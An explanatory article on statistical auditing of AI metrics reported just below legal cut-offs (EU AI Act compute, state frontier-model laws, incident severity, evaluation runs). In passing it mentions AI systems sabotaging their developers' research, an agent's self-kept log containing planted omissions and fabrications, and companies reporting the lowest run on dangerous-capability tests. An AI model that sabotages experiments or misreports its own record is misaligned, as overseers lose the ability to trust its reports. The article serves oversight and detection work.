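# Detecting AI metrics that are reported just below a cut-off

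## Reporting cut-offs for AI and why figures gather just below them

A reporting cut-off is a number in a law or rule at which a duty begins. Tax codes, pollution permits and accounting rules contain many of them, and firms below a cut-off file a short form or nothing at all instead of meeting the full set of obligations. Legislators now use cut-offs for artificial intelligence too. Most of these concern training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to adjust a model's internal numbers to fit a large body of data, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Others concern a company's revenue, its number of users or the harm that an incident caused.

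In nearly all of these cases, the company calculates the figure itself, and a company close to the cut-off has a reason to end up below it. When many companies share that reason, or one company faces the same cut-off many times, the reported figures may cluster just below it. An auditor with the right records can test for this clustering.

### The cut-offs as they stand in December 2026

The best-known cut-off in the European Union's AI Act is 10^25 FLOP of training compute. It applies to general-purpose AI models, which can carry out many different tasks and power chatbots. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which puts it in the class of models with systemic risk. Its provider, the company that places it on the EU market, must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report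 serious incidents and keep the model secure.

The provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will cross it. Those two weeks can start before training does. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) reason that companies allocate computing power well before a large run, so the Commission expects an estimate before the run begins. A provider whose estimate is below 10^25 does not have to notify the Commission, but is still expected to track its compute throughout the model's life.

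Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update to the 10^25 threshold and that tens of models would probably pass it within months. The Commission included a review of the threshold among its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). It can change the number by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, but does not seem to have done so. The Digital Omnibus, the regulation that amended the AI Act in July 2026, mainly postponed deadlines for high-risk systems and left the core requirements alone, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. But providers of general-purpose models now risk fines for breaches, which the Commission has had the power to impose since 2 August 2026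 (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

Three American states set the compute cut-off ten times higher. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers "frontier models", which are general models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Their developers have to publish a short transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. A developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and also has to publish and follow a safety framework.

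New York ended up with the same pair of numbers after an amendment. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* originally identified large developers by compute. The amendment replaced that test with California's revenue test, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely*. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

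The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has the same two limits. It became law in July 2026 and also takes effect on 1 January 2027, though its duties on safety frameworks and yearly independent audits start in 2028. Of the three state laws, only California's is therefore in effect in December 2026. Only large frontier developers will have to commission the Illinois audits, so a company that puts its own training total at 9.8 × 10^25 will not have to hire an auditor who might check that figure.

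The state laws also contain less obvious cut-offs. In all three, a risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. New York specifies that a fall in share value is not damage. Deadlines are cut-offs too. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours for reporting a critical safety incident, starting when the developer has learned enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, which is determined from the developer's own records.

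Under the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms and search engines, a service that averages at least 45 million monthly users in the EU can be designated "very large". It must then carry out risk assessments and undergo yearly independent audits. Services publish their own averages every six months. Telegram has published its figures, as has OpenAI for ChatGPT's search function.

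### How a developer arrives at its number

Often nobody outside the company sees the compute figure. California doesn't require transparency reports to include it, so a developer decides for itself whether the law applies to it. The EU does ask for the total, to two significant figures and with a description of the method, but only from providers who notify because they are at or over the cut-off. Providers below it generally keep the figure in technical documentation that the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these rules, can request. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions, considering among other factors whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

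The EU guidelines explain what a company has to include in its compute total in more detail than the American statutes, which mention only the original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modifications. The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. This includes the main training run, later fine-tuning, and the generation of synthetic data (training data produced by another model) if the data are not publicly accessible. Discarded data count too, so a company that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to include the compute for all 100. If a company merges several models into one, it has to include the compute behind each of them.

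The exclusions are at least as interesting to an auditor. A provider need not count:

- compute for synthetic data that anyone can access
- evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave)
- exploratory research and failed experiments whose only product is what people learned from them
- the training of a parent model whose outputs teach a smaller one, a technique called distillation
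- the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score outputs during training
- repeated calculations that serve only to save memory

Most of these exclusions are sensible, but several give companies some choice over the total they report. Two companies could do the same work and reach different totals because only one published its synthetic data. A company could also train a very large parent model, distil it into a smaller one, and leave the parent's compute out of the smaller model's total.

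Other parts of the guidelines rule out obvious ways to stay below the cut-off. Operations count equally whatever their numerical precision. If a provider continues to train its own model, the result is still the same model, so renaming it does not reset the count. The guidelines are not binding, however, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what the Act means.

With the scope decided, the provider picks a method of estimation. The hardware-based method multiplies four quantities:

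C = N × L × H × U

Here C is training compute, N the number of processors, L their running time in seconds, H their peak speed in operations per second, and U the average share of that peak they achieved. The architecture-based method counts the operations the model's design requires. For many large language models, the count is C ≈ 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters (the model's internal numbers) and D the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data.

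A worked example from the Commission shows how a single assumption can move a model across a cut-off. An image generator took 200,000 processor-hours, or 720 million processor-seconds, to train. The Commission assumes a peak of 3 × 10^14 operations per second and 50% utilisation, which gives roughly 10^23 FLOP. The unrounded figure is 1.08 × 10^23, just above a lower EU cut-off, since the Commission treats training compute above 10^23 as a sign that a model which generates language, images or video is general-purpose. At 45% utilisation, the same run comes to 9.7 × 10^22, which is below the cut-off. An outsider would struggle to check the utilisation figure without the logs.

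The Commission accepts that such estimates are rough. A provider may use any method as long as the result is, in its best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported estimate, and it should document its assumptions. Because the margin is a share of the reported value, a reported 9.5 × 10^24 is compatible with a true value between 0.7 × 9.5 × 10^24 = 6.65 × 10^24 and 1.3 × 9.5 × 10^24 = 1.235 × 10^25. The upper end is well over the cut-off.

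Only a reported value below about 7.7 × 10^24 puts the true value safely under 10^25, and only one above about 1.43 × 10^25 puts it safely over. If the reported value is between those two numbers, the true value can be on either side of 10^25 even when the estimate meets the Commission's standard of accuracy. A company still may not deliberately report the bottom of its range, because the estimate has to reflect its best judgement, but a single figure gives little evidence of whether it does.

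### Bunching, and three ways to end up below the line

A single report of 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP is therefore not evidence of manipulation. Some models will use about that much compute anyway, and a very capable model may come in under 10^26 FLOP only because its developer found efficient methods. Any evidence would come from the pattern across many reports.

Bunching means that more values lie just on the favourable side of a cut-off than would be expected from the rest of the distribution. Suppose a regulator sorts the compute totals of several hundred models into bands 10^24 wide, and about twenty models fall into each band up to 9 × 10^24 and each band from 1.2 × 10^25 upwards. One would then expect about twenty in the last band before the cut-off. If that band holds forty-five and the band just after the cut-off holds four, chance is a poor explanation.

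Three kinds of behaviour can produce this pattern, and some deserve much more blame than others. False reporting is stating a value that differs from the true one, as when a company's logs add up to 1.6 × 10^25 but it reports 9.5 × 10^24. Real avoidance is changing the activity itself so that the true value falls below the cut-off, as when a company stops a training run early at 9.5 × 10^24. This is normally legal, and might even serve the law's purpose if legislators wanted fewer very large models. Measurement discretion is choosing, within the rules, the method or run that gives the more favourable value. For example, a company might estimate its compute as 1.04 × 10^25 from the hardware and 9.6 × 10^24 from the architecture, and report the lower figure.

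In practice, false reporting is hard to distinguish from measurement discretion, and the 30% margin makes it harder. If a company reported 9.5 × 10^24 when the true total was 1.2 × 10^25, the error would be within the margin. Whether the report was false would depend on what the company knew when it made the estimate, which readers cannot tell from the published number.

Sometimes the favourable side of a cut-off is above it. If a rule required people to review at least 95% of an AI system's outputs in some sensitive use, operators would want to be above that line, and the suspicious pattern would be many reports at 95.1% or 95.3% and very few at 94.8%.

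An early and much-cited case comes from policing. Around 1970, a theft in Washington, D.C. counted towards the official index of serious crime if the stolen goods were worth $50 or more. The city's police valued the goods themselves and were under political pressure to bring the crime rate down. Seidman and Couzens, in *Getting the Crime Rate Down* (1974), found suspiciously many thefts valued just under $50 and concluded that downgrading explained at least part of the reported fall in crime. A second-hand bicycle has no exact price, so the clustering alone could not show whether an officer who valued one at $45 was lying or choosing the lower of two defensible figures.

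The psychologist Donald Campbell used the Washington figures to illustrate what people now call Campbell's law: the more heavily officials rely on a quantitative indicator for decisions, the more prone it is to corruption and the more it distorts the activity it was meant to monitor. Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart put forward in 1975 in a discussion of monetary policy, holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. Both laws concern indicators in general and give an auditor little idea of where to look for distortion. A cut-off, however, concentrates the incentive at one known value, so the distortion should be largest there and fade with distance, which an auditor can test.

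No published study appears to have applied these tests to AI developers' internal logs. The logs are private, and regulators have barely begun to ask for documents. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 29 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* lists the subjects as safety, security, outside evaluations, monitoring, copyright and training data, and does not mention compute totals. Most evidence on how well the tests work comes from tax, accounting, pollution, schools and health care, where investigators have had the records for decades.

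## Which records to obtain and what to settle before looking at them

To detect bunching, an auditor needs event-level records, with one row for each incident, computing job or evaluation run, including all the rows that did not count towards the reported total. A quarterly total, such as eleven serious incidents, is a single number with no distribution to test. It also excludes the incidents just under the cut-off, which matter most for detecting bunching and are never reported to the regulator. The auditor can also use event-level records to recompute the total and see which decisions changed it.

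### The fields to ask for

Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, define an audit trail as a chronological, tamper-evident record that links technical events, such as training runs and evaluations, to the people who approved them. For testing a cut-off, the useful part of such a trail comes down to seven fields:

- **Raw value**, before any rounding. A severity of 6.96 becomes 7.0 if the company rounds it and 6.9 if the company drops the last digit, which matters a lot when the cut-off is 7.0.
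- **Time** of the event, of the first entry and of every later change.
- **Method version**, meaning the severity scale, scoring program or compute formula in use that day.
- **Edits**, each with the old value, the editor's name and the reason.
- **Exclusions**, with reasons. An example is a computing job that the company labelled exploratory research, which the EU guidelines let it leave out of a model's total.
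- **Repeat runs**, all of them, including failed and abandoned ones.
- **Links** between jobs or accounts that belong together. A training run that engineers stopped and resumed can appear as two jobs, each well below the cut-off, and one person with three accounts can count as three users.

Some evaluation software already keeps many of these records. Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), writes a log for each task with the input, output and score of every test item, according to UK AISI's *Log Files*. A run that crashes also leaves a log, and a retry creates a new file without overwriting the old one. If someone corrects a score with the editing function, the log keeps the original value and can include the editor's name and reason. Inspect can also store a model's answers and score them later, according to UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow*. The scorer's version therefore needs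 its own field, because the date of a run does not show which scoring rules produced its result.

Several other AI metrics would leave suitable records. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking how far AI has automated AI research and whether human oversight is keeping up. One is the number of times an AI system tried to subvert an AI company's own research, for instance by sabotaging an experiment. For each incident, the company would record what the system attempted, when and in what context, how staff detected it, its severity and its apparent cause. Severity includes the damage the attempt would have done if it had succeeded, which leaves a lot of room for judgement around any cut-off.

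Another metric is the share of AI-generated work, such as code changes, that turns out to have defects. The record would show the kind of review each piece received, any defects and their severity, and whether anyone found them before the work went into use.

Chan and colleagues also want companies to break down their compute use by activity. They expect that companies already track compute closely because it is expensive, and think the hard part is sorting it into categories such as pre-training, experiments and evaluation. An auditor should examine that sorting most closely, since it determines which jobs count towards a model's total.

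Several more metrics on the list are based on evaluation runs, and each run can leave a log. Chan and colleagues warn that companies could omit weak results or report them selectively, and that outsiders might struggle to verify any figure a company collects about itself.

Companies do not yet face much legal pressure to keep such logs. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically, but only from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that Article 12 does not name the records that would settle any particular claim, so the auditor has to name them.

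### What a tamper-evident log can show

An edit history is weak evidence if the person who made the edits can delete it. Inspect's editing function preserves the old score, but anyone with write access can load a log file, change it and save it over the original. Deleting the whole file is even easier, and the remaining file names don't show that a run is missing, because they contain a time and a random-looking identifier rather than a running number.

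The usual remedy is an append-only log, in which staff can add entries but not change old ones. A correction is a new entry that refers to the earlier one. To make violations visible, the software links the entries with hashes. A hash is a short string that a formula computes from a piece of data, and changing a single digit of the data gives a completely different string. *AuditWeave* (2026) describes the standard construction, in which the hash of each entry depends on the entry's position, its content and the hash before it:

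hᵢ = H(i, entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Suppose entry 500 records a severity of 7.2 and someone later changes it to 6.9. The entry's hash no longer matches its content. If that person recomputes the hash, it no longer matches the copy stored in entry 501. Updating that copy creates the same problem for entry 501, and so on to the end of the log. Inserting, deleting or reordering entries also creates mismatches.

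Someone who controls the whole log can get around this by recomputing every later hash, which a computer can do very quickly. They can also cut entries off the end, because the first 3,000 entries of a valid chain of 4,000 are themselves a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026) therefore recommends that a second party hold the latest hash, and its verifier also checks the number of entries against a figure kept outside the log. If a regulator receives the latest hash and the entry count every Friday, the company can rewrite only the entries added since the last Friday without being detected.

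Even then, the chain protects only what was entered. If an employee enters 6.9 for an incident that deserved 7.4, the entry is still valid, and if nobody logs an incident, there is no entry to check. Developers of these systems tend to be open about these limits. For example, *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) lists completeness as a non-goal of its recorder.

Zhao cites an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that an AI agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a separate log kept outside the agent's software flagged all 28.

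The auditor wants at least one record that the reporting team does not write, such as customer complaints for incidents or the cloud provider's bills for compute. The auditor then compares it with the team's own records, looking in the case of incidents for complaints with no incident entry and entries with no supporting complaint.

A gap in the log does not prove concealment, because loggers can also drop entries under heavy load. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) reports tests in which existing tamper-evident loggers lost up to 98% of entries this way. Overload is a more likely explanation than concealment if entries go missing in the busiest hours, but it is less convincing if most of the missing entries are severe incidents.

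### Reporting the best of several runs

The list of repeat runs deserves its own attention because a company can use it to get below a cut-off without a single false entry. Suppose a rule requires extra safeguards for any model that scores 20 or more on a test of dangerous capabilities. A model's true score is 22, and individual runs vary around it with a standard error of 3, following a normal distribution. The probability that one run comes in below the cut-off is

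Φ((20 − 22) / 3) = Φ(−0.67) ≈ 0.25

where Φ is the normal distribution's cumulative probability. If the company makes five independent runs, the lowest is below 20 unless all five are at or above it, so the probability is 1 − 0.7475⁵ ≈ 0.77. Averaging the runs has the opposite effect, because the average gets closer to the true score as the number of runs grows.

| Number of runs | Lowest run is below 20 | Average is below 20 |
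|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 44% | 17% |
| 5 | 77% | 7% |
| 10 | 95% | 2% |

Whether this causes bunching depends on how the company chooses which run to report. A company that always makes five runs and reports the lowest shifts its whole distribution of scores down without creating a jump at 20. A company that stops as soon as a run falls below 20, and otherwise reports its fifth run, creates a jump. For models like this one, reported scores would be almost ten times as dense just below 20 as just above it. A test for bunching can detect the second practice but will probably miss the first, which can be detected only from a full list of runs.

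The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, but runs on the same questions may share part of their error. If the correlation between runs is 0.5, the chance that the lowest of five falls below 20 drops from 77% to about 57%. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) works out a similar correction for model variants that a company tests in private. In its illustrative scenarios, 27 related variants needed the same correction as between 5 and 19 independent ones.

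The figure of 27 comes from the best-known case of selective reporting in AI, which concerns a leaderboard rather than a regulation. Chatbot Arena ranks models by the votes of people who compare two anonymous answers. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Chatbot Arena let a few companies test several variants in private and publish only the score they preferred. The researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release but could not see their scores, so how much Meta gained is unknown.

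To measure the effect directly, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the gap is ordinary noise, but a company free to choose would have published 1069. The researchers, several of whom worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, mainly recommended that nobody be able to withdraw a score after submission.

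Later work suggests the problem extends beyond one leaderboard. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) simulated systems with identical true performance and reported the best score each achieved. The reported score was 1.5 percentage points too high with 3 tries and 4.0 points too high with 50. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) examined published scores for embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. Most models' published scores were above the median of what they achieved across plausible prompts. This need not be deliberate, since a developer may report the score from the prompt that worked best during development. An auditor would treat it as measurement discretion unless the records showed something worse.

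Choosing the best run can also be reasonable. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) gave AI coding agents the same job many times and found that the quality of the results varied about twenty times as much as the scoring noise. The best attempt was still better when tested on data not used to choose it. A company that ships the product of its best attempt can fairly report that attempt's score. Reporting the lowest run on a dangerous-capability test is much harder to defend, because users will run the model many more times than the company did and some of those runs will show more capability.

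Public documents rarely show which of these happened. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). Of these reports, 22 copied some or all of their comparison scores from other reports, and only 8 included any evaluation by a third party. Yang and Chen note that the number of privately tested variants behind a leaderboard score is still not public. An auditor should ask for the run list first, then compare it with the computing bills.

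### What to put in writing first

Auditors can mislead themselves in much the same way through threshold-shopping. An auditor might look for bunching within 0.1 points of the cut-off, find nothing, try 0.2, then 0.3, and report the first width that gives a warning. With five independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Tests on overlapping windows are not independent, so the true figure would be lower, but still above 5%. An auditor who wants to keep a client happy can also try different widths until one gives no warning.

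The defence is to write the analysis plan before opening the data. Zhao makes this part of the definition of an auditable claim: the policy and its version, the events and period covered, the records and who writes them, and the decision rule all have to be fixed before anyone reads a record. For a test of bunching the plan should settle six things:

1. **The unit.** One incident, one model or one run, and how to treat records that belong together.
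2. **The cut-off**, taken from the rule in force at the time, including whether a value exactly on it counts.
3. **The favourable side**, which is usually below but sometimes above.
4. **The window**, or how far from the cut-off a record can be and still enter the test.
5. **The test**, including how it will handle rounded values.
6. **The alarm level**, the probability of a false alarm that the auditor will accept.

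The choice of unit of analysis often decides the result. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) compared ways of using AI to review computer code on eight cases, with three runs per case. One method found the planted defect in 22 of 24 runs and another in 14 of 24. Treating the runs as independent gave a p-value (the probability of a difference at least that large if only chance were at work) of 0.017. But runs on the same case mostly succeeded or failed together, and when Kwon grouped them by case, the p-value rose to 0.0625, above the conventional limit of 0.05. An auditor who counts forty edits of one incident as forty incidents makes the same mistake on a larger scale.

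There is no single right alarm level. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) reports every result of its hiring audits under both a strict and a relaxed threshold, and labels which is which. That is more honest than picking one threshold afterwards, but the plan should still name the level that triggers further work. Statistical corrections for running several tests work only if the auditor counts every test, including the abandoned ones.

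The plan should also cover missing records. Zhao proposes that the auditor call a claim undecidable when a necessary record is lost, name that record, and report the loss as a separate failing. Otherwise the auditor has to decide what a missing record means after seeing whom the decision would hurt. The auditor can easily prove that the plan came first by sending a dated copy to the regulator before the company hands over any data.

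In an invented example, a company that runs an AI service has a log of 4,000 incidents, with one record per incident and duplicates already merged. Staff score each incident's severity from 0 to 10, to one decimal place, and the company must report every incident that scores 7.0 or more. The favourable side is below the cut-off, where the highest possible score is 6.9. Each record holds the fields listed above and the details behind the score, such as how many people the incident affected and how long it lasted. The auditor has all 4,000 records, but the regulator receives only the incidents that score 7.0 or more.

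## Counting records on each side of the cut-off

An auditor can start with a histogram, which divides the scale into equal intervals, called bins, and shows how many records fall into each. The invented incident log keeps the raw severities to two decimals. Suppose the company drops the second one before reporting, so that the cut-off is 7.00 on the raw scale too. (If it rounded instead, the auditor would have to look for a jump at 6.95.) Near the cut-off, the log contains these incidents:

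| Raw severity | Incidents |
|---|---|
| 6.85–6.89 | 21 |
| 6.90–6.94 | 21 |
| 6.95–6.99 | 29 |
| 7.00–7.04 | 11 |
| 7.05–7.09 | 19 |
| 7.10–7.14 | 19 |

No bin may straddle the cut-off. If the auditor made the bins 0.10 wide and centred them on round numbers, the 40 incidents from 6.95 to 7.04 would fall in one bin, between bins of 42 and 38. The histogram would slope gently downwards and show nothing suspicious.

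Bin width matters too. With bins 0.10 wide that start at 7.00, the counts on either side of the cut-off are 50 and 30 instead of 29 and 11. The contrast is weaker because the wider bins include many incidents that nobody moved. Bins much narrower than the distance staff can move a score also hide a jump, because they split the surplus and the shortage into several small differences.

In company accounts, small profits are suspiciously more common than small losses, although researchers disagree about the cause. Burgstahler and Chuk (2015), in *Do scaling and selection explain earnings discontinuities?*, sorted American companies into four groups by market value, from a median of $7.5 million in the smallest group to about $2 billion in the largest. When they used $100,000 bins for every group, only the second-smallest had a clear jump at zero. When they scaled the bins to company size, from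 $20,000 to $2.5 million, all four groups had a clear jump, though they considered the result for the smallest companies inconclusive because that distribution peaked right at zero. An auditor who pools incidents from several companies could miss a real jump in the same way if one company's staff can shift a score by 0.05 and another's by 0.5.

### The caliper test

The caliper test compares the number of records in the two halves of a narrow window around the cut-off. If nobody has a reason to prefer one side, a record that close should be about as likely to fall below the cut-off as above it, like a fair coin. In the invented log, the window from 6.95 up to 7.05 holds 40 incidents, 29 below the cut-off and 11 at or above it. The probability of at least 29 heads in 40 tosses is

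P(X ≥ 29) = [C(40, 29) + C(40, 30) + … + C(40, 40)] / 2⁴⁰ ≈ 0.0032

where C(40, k) is the number of ways to get exactly k heads. This is a one-sided probability, which is appropriate only because the analysis plan named the favourable side in advance.

The test comes from research on academic journals. A result conventionally counts as statistically significant if its test statistic is above 1.96, and significant results are easier to publish. Gerber and Malhotra (2008), in *Do Statistical Reporting Standards Affect What Is Published?*, compared the number of results just above and just below that cut-off in two leading political science journals. They rejected the hypothesis of no publication bias at the 1 in 32 billion level.

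The result is rarely this clear, and when it isn't, the width of the window matters. *Publication bias and p-hacking in the effect of COVID-19 on learning* (2026) reports the test at ten widths around the 1.96 line. The result was statistically significant at two neighbouring widths but not at the other eight, and one of the narrow windows contained only three estimates. *On the reliability of published findings using the regression discontinuity design* (2021) found about three times as many political science studies just above the line as just below it at all three widths. Its result is much more convincing because it holds at every width.

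The fair coin is slightly wrong whenever the distribution slopes. Severe incidents are usually rarer than mild ones, so even an honest log will have somewhat more records just below 7.0 than just above. Suppose incidents become half as common with each extra point of severity. In a window that extends a distance h on each side, the expected share below the cut-off is then

p = 1 / (1 + 2⁻ʰ)

For h = 0.05, the chance that an honest record in the window falls below the cut-off is 0.509. Using this instead of 0.5 makes little difference, since the probability of 29 or more below only rises from 0.0032 to 0.0044. For h = 0.5, the chance is 0.586. An honest log with 400 incidents in that wider window would have about 234 below and 166 above, and a fair-coin test would give a probability of about 0.0004 for a count at least that high. An auditor relying on that test would wrongly suspect manipulation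 when the incidents follow a normal distribution.

To correct for this, the auditor estimates the slope from records far enough from the cut-off that nobody had a reason to move them, and replaces the one-half in the test with the share that slope predicts. If the slope is uncertain, the auditor can calculate how steep it would have to be to explain the result. Here the number of incidents would have to halve with every tenth of a point to bring the probability up to about 0.05, and the other bins in the table show no such decline.

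Bugni and Canay (2018), in *Testing Continuity of a Density via g-order statistics*, take a chosen number of records nearest the cut-off, rather than all records within a chosen distance of it, and count how many fall on each side. But they note that, for any sample size, a smooth distribution can be so steep that no test could distinguish it from a jump.

The caliper test needs few assumptions, but it detects only a jump at the cut-off and doesn't estimate the total bias, as *Beyond Publication-Bias Detection* (2026) points out.

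### Comparing a bin with its neighbours

Accounting researchers more often use the standardised difference, which David Burgstahler and Ilia Dichev introduced in 1997. It compares the count in one bin, nᵢ, with the average of the bins on either side, and divides the gap by its standard deviation:

z = [nᵢ − (nᵢ₋₁ + nᵢ₊₁) / 2] / √V

V = N pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + ¼ N (pᵢ₋₁ + pᵢ₊₁)(1 − pᵢ₋₁ − pᵢ₊₁)

N is the total number of records and pᵢ is the share of them in bin i. If the distribution is smooth and roughly straight across the three bins, z should approximately follow a standard normal distribution, so values above about 2 or below about −2 are unusual.

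In an example from Chardonnens's thesis on earnings benchmarks, 25 of 2,500 companies report a small loss, while the neighbouring bins hold 30 and 50. The expected count is 40, so the shortage is 15. The variance is 44.1 and z is −2.26. If every count doubles, z becomes −3.19 although the shape of the distribution is the same. An auditor therefore can't use z to rank companies by how much they manipulate, because a company with more records will get a z further from zero for the same behaviour.

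The variance formula also omits a term for the slight negative correlation between bin counts, which arises because a record in one bin cannot be in another. Lahr (2014), in *An improved test for earnings management using kernel density estimation*, gives this term as N pᵢ(pᵢ₋₁ + pᵢ₊₁). It adds only 0.8 to the variance in Chardonnens' example, but it matters more when the bins hold a large share of all the records.

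A more serious problem is that manipulation also changes the neighbouring bins. In the invented log, the bin just below the cut-off has 29 incidents and its neighbours have 21 and 11. The neighbours average 16, so the surplus appears to be 13 and z is 2.1. But the 11 is probably low because incidents moved out of that bin. If we replace it with the next bin up, which has 19, the average rises to 20, the surplus falls to 9 and z falls to 1.4. Moving incidents out of a neighbouring bin therefore exaggerates the surplus, but it cannot cause a false alarm in a log that nobody manipulated, because no incidents moved.

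False alarms are more likely when the distribution peaks at the cut-off. The top of a peak is always higher than the average of its two sides, so z can be large without any manipulation. This is why Burgstahler and Chuk were cautious about their smallest companies.

### Round numbers and digit tests

People who estimate a number tend to choose a round one, so records pile up at whole and half numbers, which statisticians call heaping. This complicates the count because legislators also tend to choose round numbers for cut-offs. If staff often settle on exactly 7.0, the heap is on the reportable side of the cut-off and can hide bunching just below it. The EU's compute rule has the opposite problem because it only covers models that exceed 10^25 FLOP. A heap of estimates at exactly 10^25 would be on the side that favours developers, even if everyone had merely rounded.

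Rounding can also create a jump without any manipulation. Earlier researchers found a jump at zero in the difference between companies' earnings per share and analysts' forecasts, and took it as a sign that managers adjusted reported earnings to meet the forecasts. Lahr found that a simple rounding mechanism could explain the jump, since analysts usually round their forecasts to whole cents.

An auditor can check the result by repeating the test at placebo cut-offs, values with no legal meaning, such as 6.0 and 8.0 in the invented log. If the same pattern appears there, rounding habits are a better explanation than the reporting duty. But people can also manipulate figures to reach round numbers. Burgstahler and Chuk found a significant surplus of earnings per share just above nine of the ten multiples of 10 cents up to $1.00, which is consistent with managers raising reported earnings from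 29 cents to 30. The auditor should therefore include some placebo cut-offs that aren't round.

Digit tests look for odd patterns in the digits of reported numbers. The best known uses Benford's law, under which the first digit of a number is d with probability log₁₀(1 + 1/d), or 30.1% for a 1 and 4.6% for a 9. The law works reasonably well for figures that span several orders of magnitude, such as a large company's invoices. Severities from 0 to 10 don't span that range, so a log of them could fail the test badly even if nobody had manipulated it. Bunching just below 10^25 FLOP would produce too many leading 9s, but the same would happen if several developers happened to train models of about that size in the same year.

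Other tests use the last digit, which in precise measurements should take each value about equally often. People who invent figures tend to favour some digits, so these tests can help detect, for example, made-up utilisation figures for hundreds of computing jobs. They are poor at detecting bunching. If the last digits of the 4,000 reported severities were evenly spread, each would appear about 400 times, with a standard deviation of 19. Moving nine incidents down to 6.9 would produce about 409 nines, an excess of only half a standard deviation. Too many 0s and 5s usually mean only that staff were estimating.

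### Ambulances and the eight-minute target

English ambulance services in the early 2000s are an unusually good test case, because inspectors examined both the distribution of response times and how staff had recorded the calls. The government wanted ambulances to arrive within eight minutes for 75% of calls that might be immediately life-threatening. From 2002 this was a key target in each service's published star rating, and the chief executive of a service with no stars could lose their job.

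Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, found that the distribution of response times differed between services. In one service, the number of calls declined unevenly as times got longer, with no obvious jump at eight minutes, as one would expect from honest records. Others had a small step or bulge around eight minutes, and one had a dramatic spike. Another had a spike at every whole minute because staff had entered many of the times by hand, to the nearest minute. An auditor who looked only at the eight-minute mark could easily have mistaken that service's poor record-keeping for cheating.

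Where there was a clear break, the inspectors fitted a regression line to the number of calls at each response time from 7:01 to 8:00 and used it to predict the total from 8:01 to 9:00. The actual number fell outside the 95% prediction interval in most of the cases they judged significant. Like the standardised difference, this method could have overstated the shortage, because any calls staff had moved into the minute before the target helped to set the prediction for the minute after it.

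The inspectors had also discovered that one service "corrected" times of more than eight minutes to less than eight, mainly because staff felt under pressure to record the right answer. A reanalysis of data from all the English services found such corrections in about a third of them. The inspectors estimated that even the largest corrections raised a service's reported performance by at most 6%, while reported performance had risen by up to 20%. So a service could have an obvious jump at eight minutes and still have become much faster.

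Staff at many services also alleged that colleagues put a call in the most urgent category only if an ambulance could arrive in time, or changed the category afterwards. The inspectors found hard evidence of this only once, but the share of emergency calls in that category varied fivefold between services. Moving a call to another category removes it from the histogram, so the auditor also needs the records of less urgent calls.

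### When only six models are near the line

Few frontier AI models are close to any one compute cut-off, so there are far fewer records to count than with ambulance calls. Suppose there are six models in the window. If all six are below the cut-off, the fair-coin probability is (1/2)⁶, or 0.016. If only five are below, the probability of five or more is 7/64, or 0.11. Most auditors would not treat that as a warning, so one honest developer just above the cut-off is enough to make the evidence inconclusive.

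Bugni and Canay calculate that a two-sided version of the test needs at least six records to give a warning at the 5% level and at least eight at the 1% level, even if every record is on the same side. With only six records, the test also has very little power, meaning it will usually miss real manipulation. If manipulation raised each model's chance of falling below the cut-off from 50% to 75%, all six would be below it only 18% of the time. With 40 records and the same 75% chance, the test would give a warning about 95% of the time.

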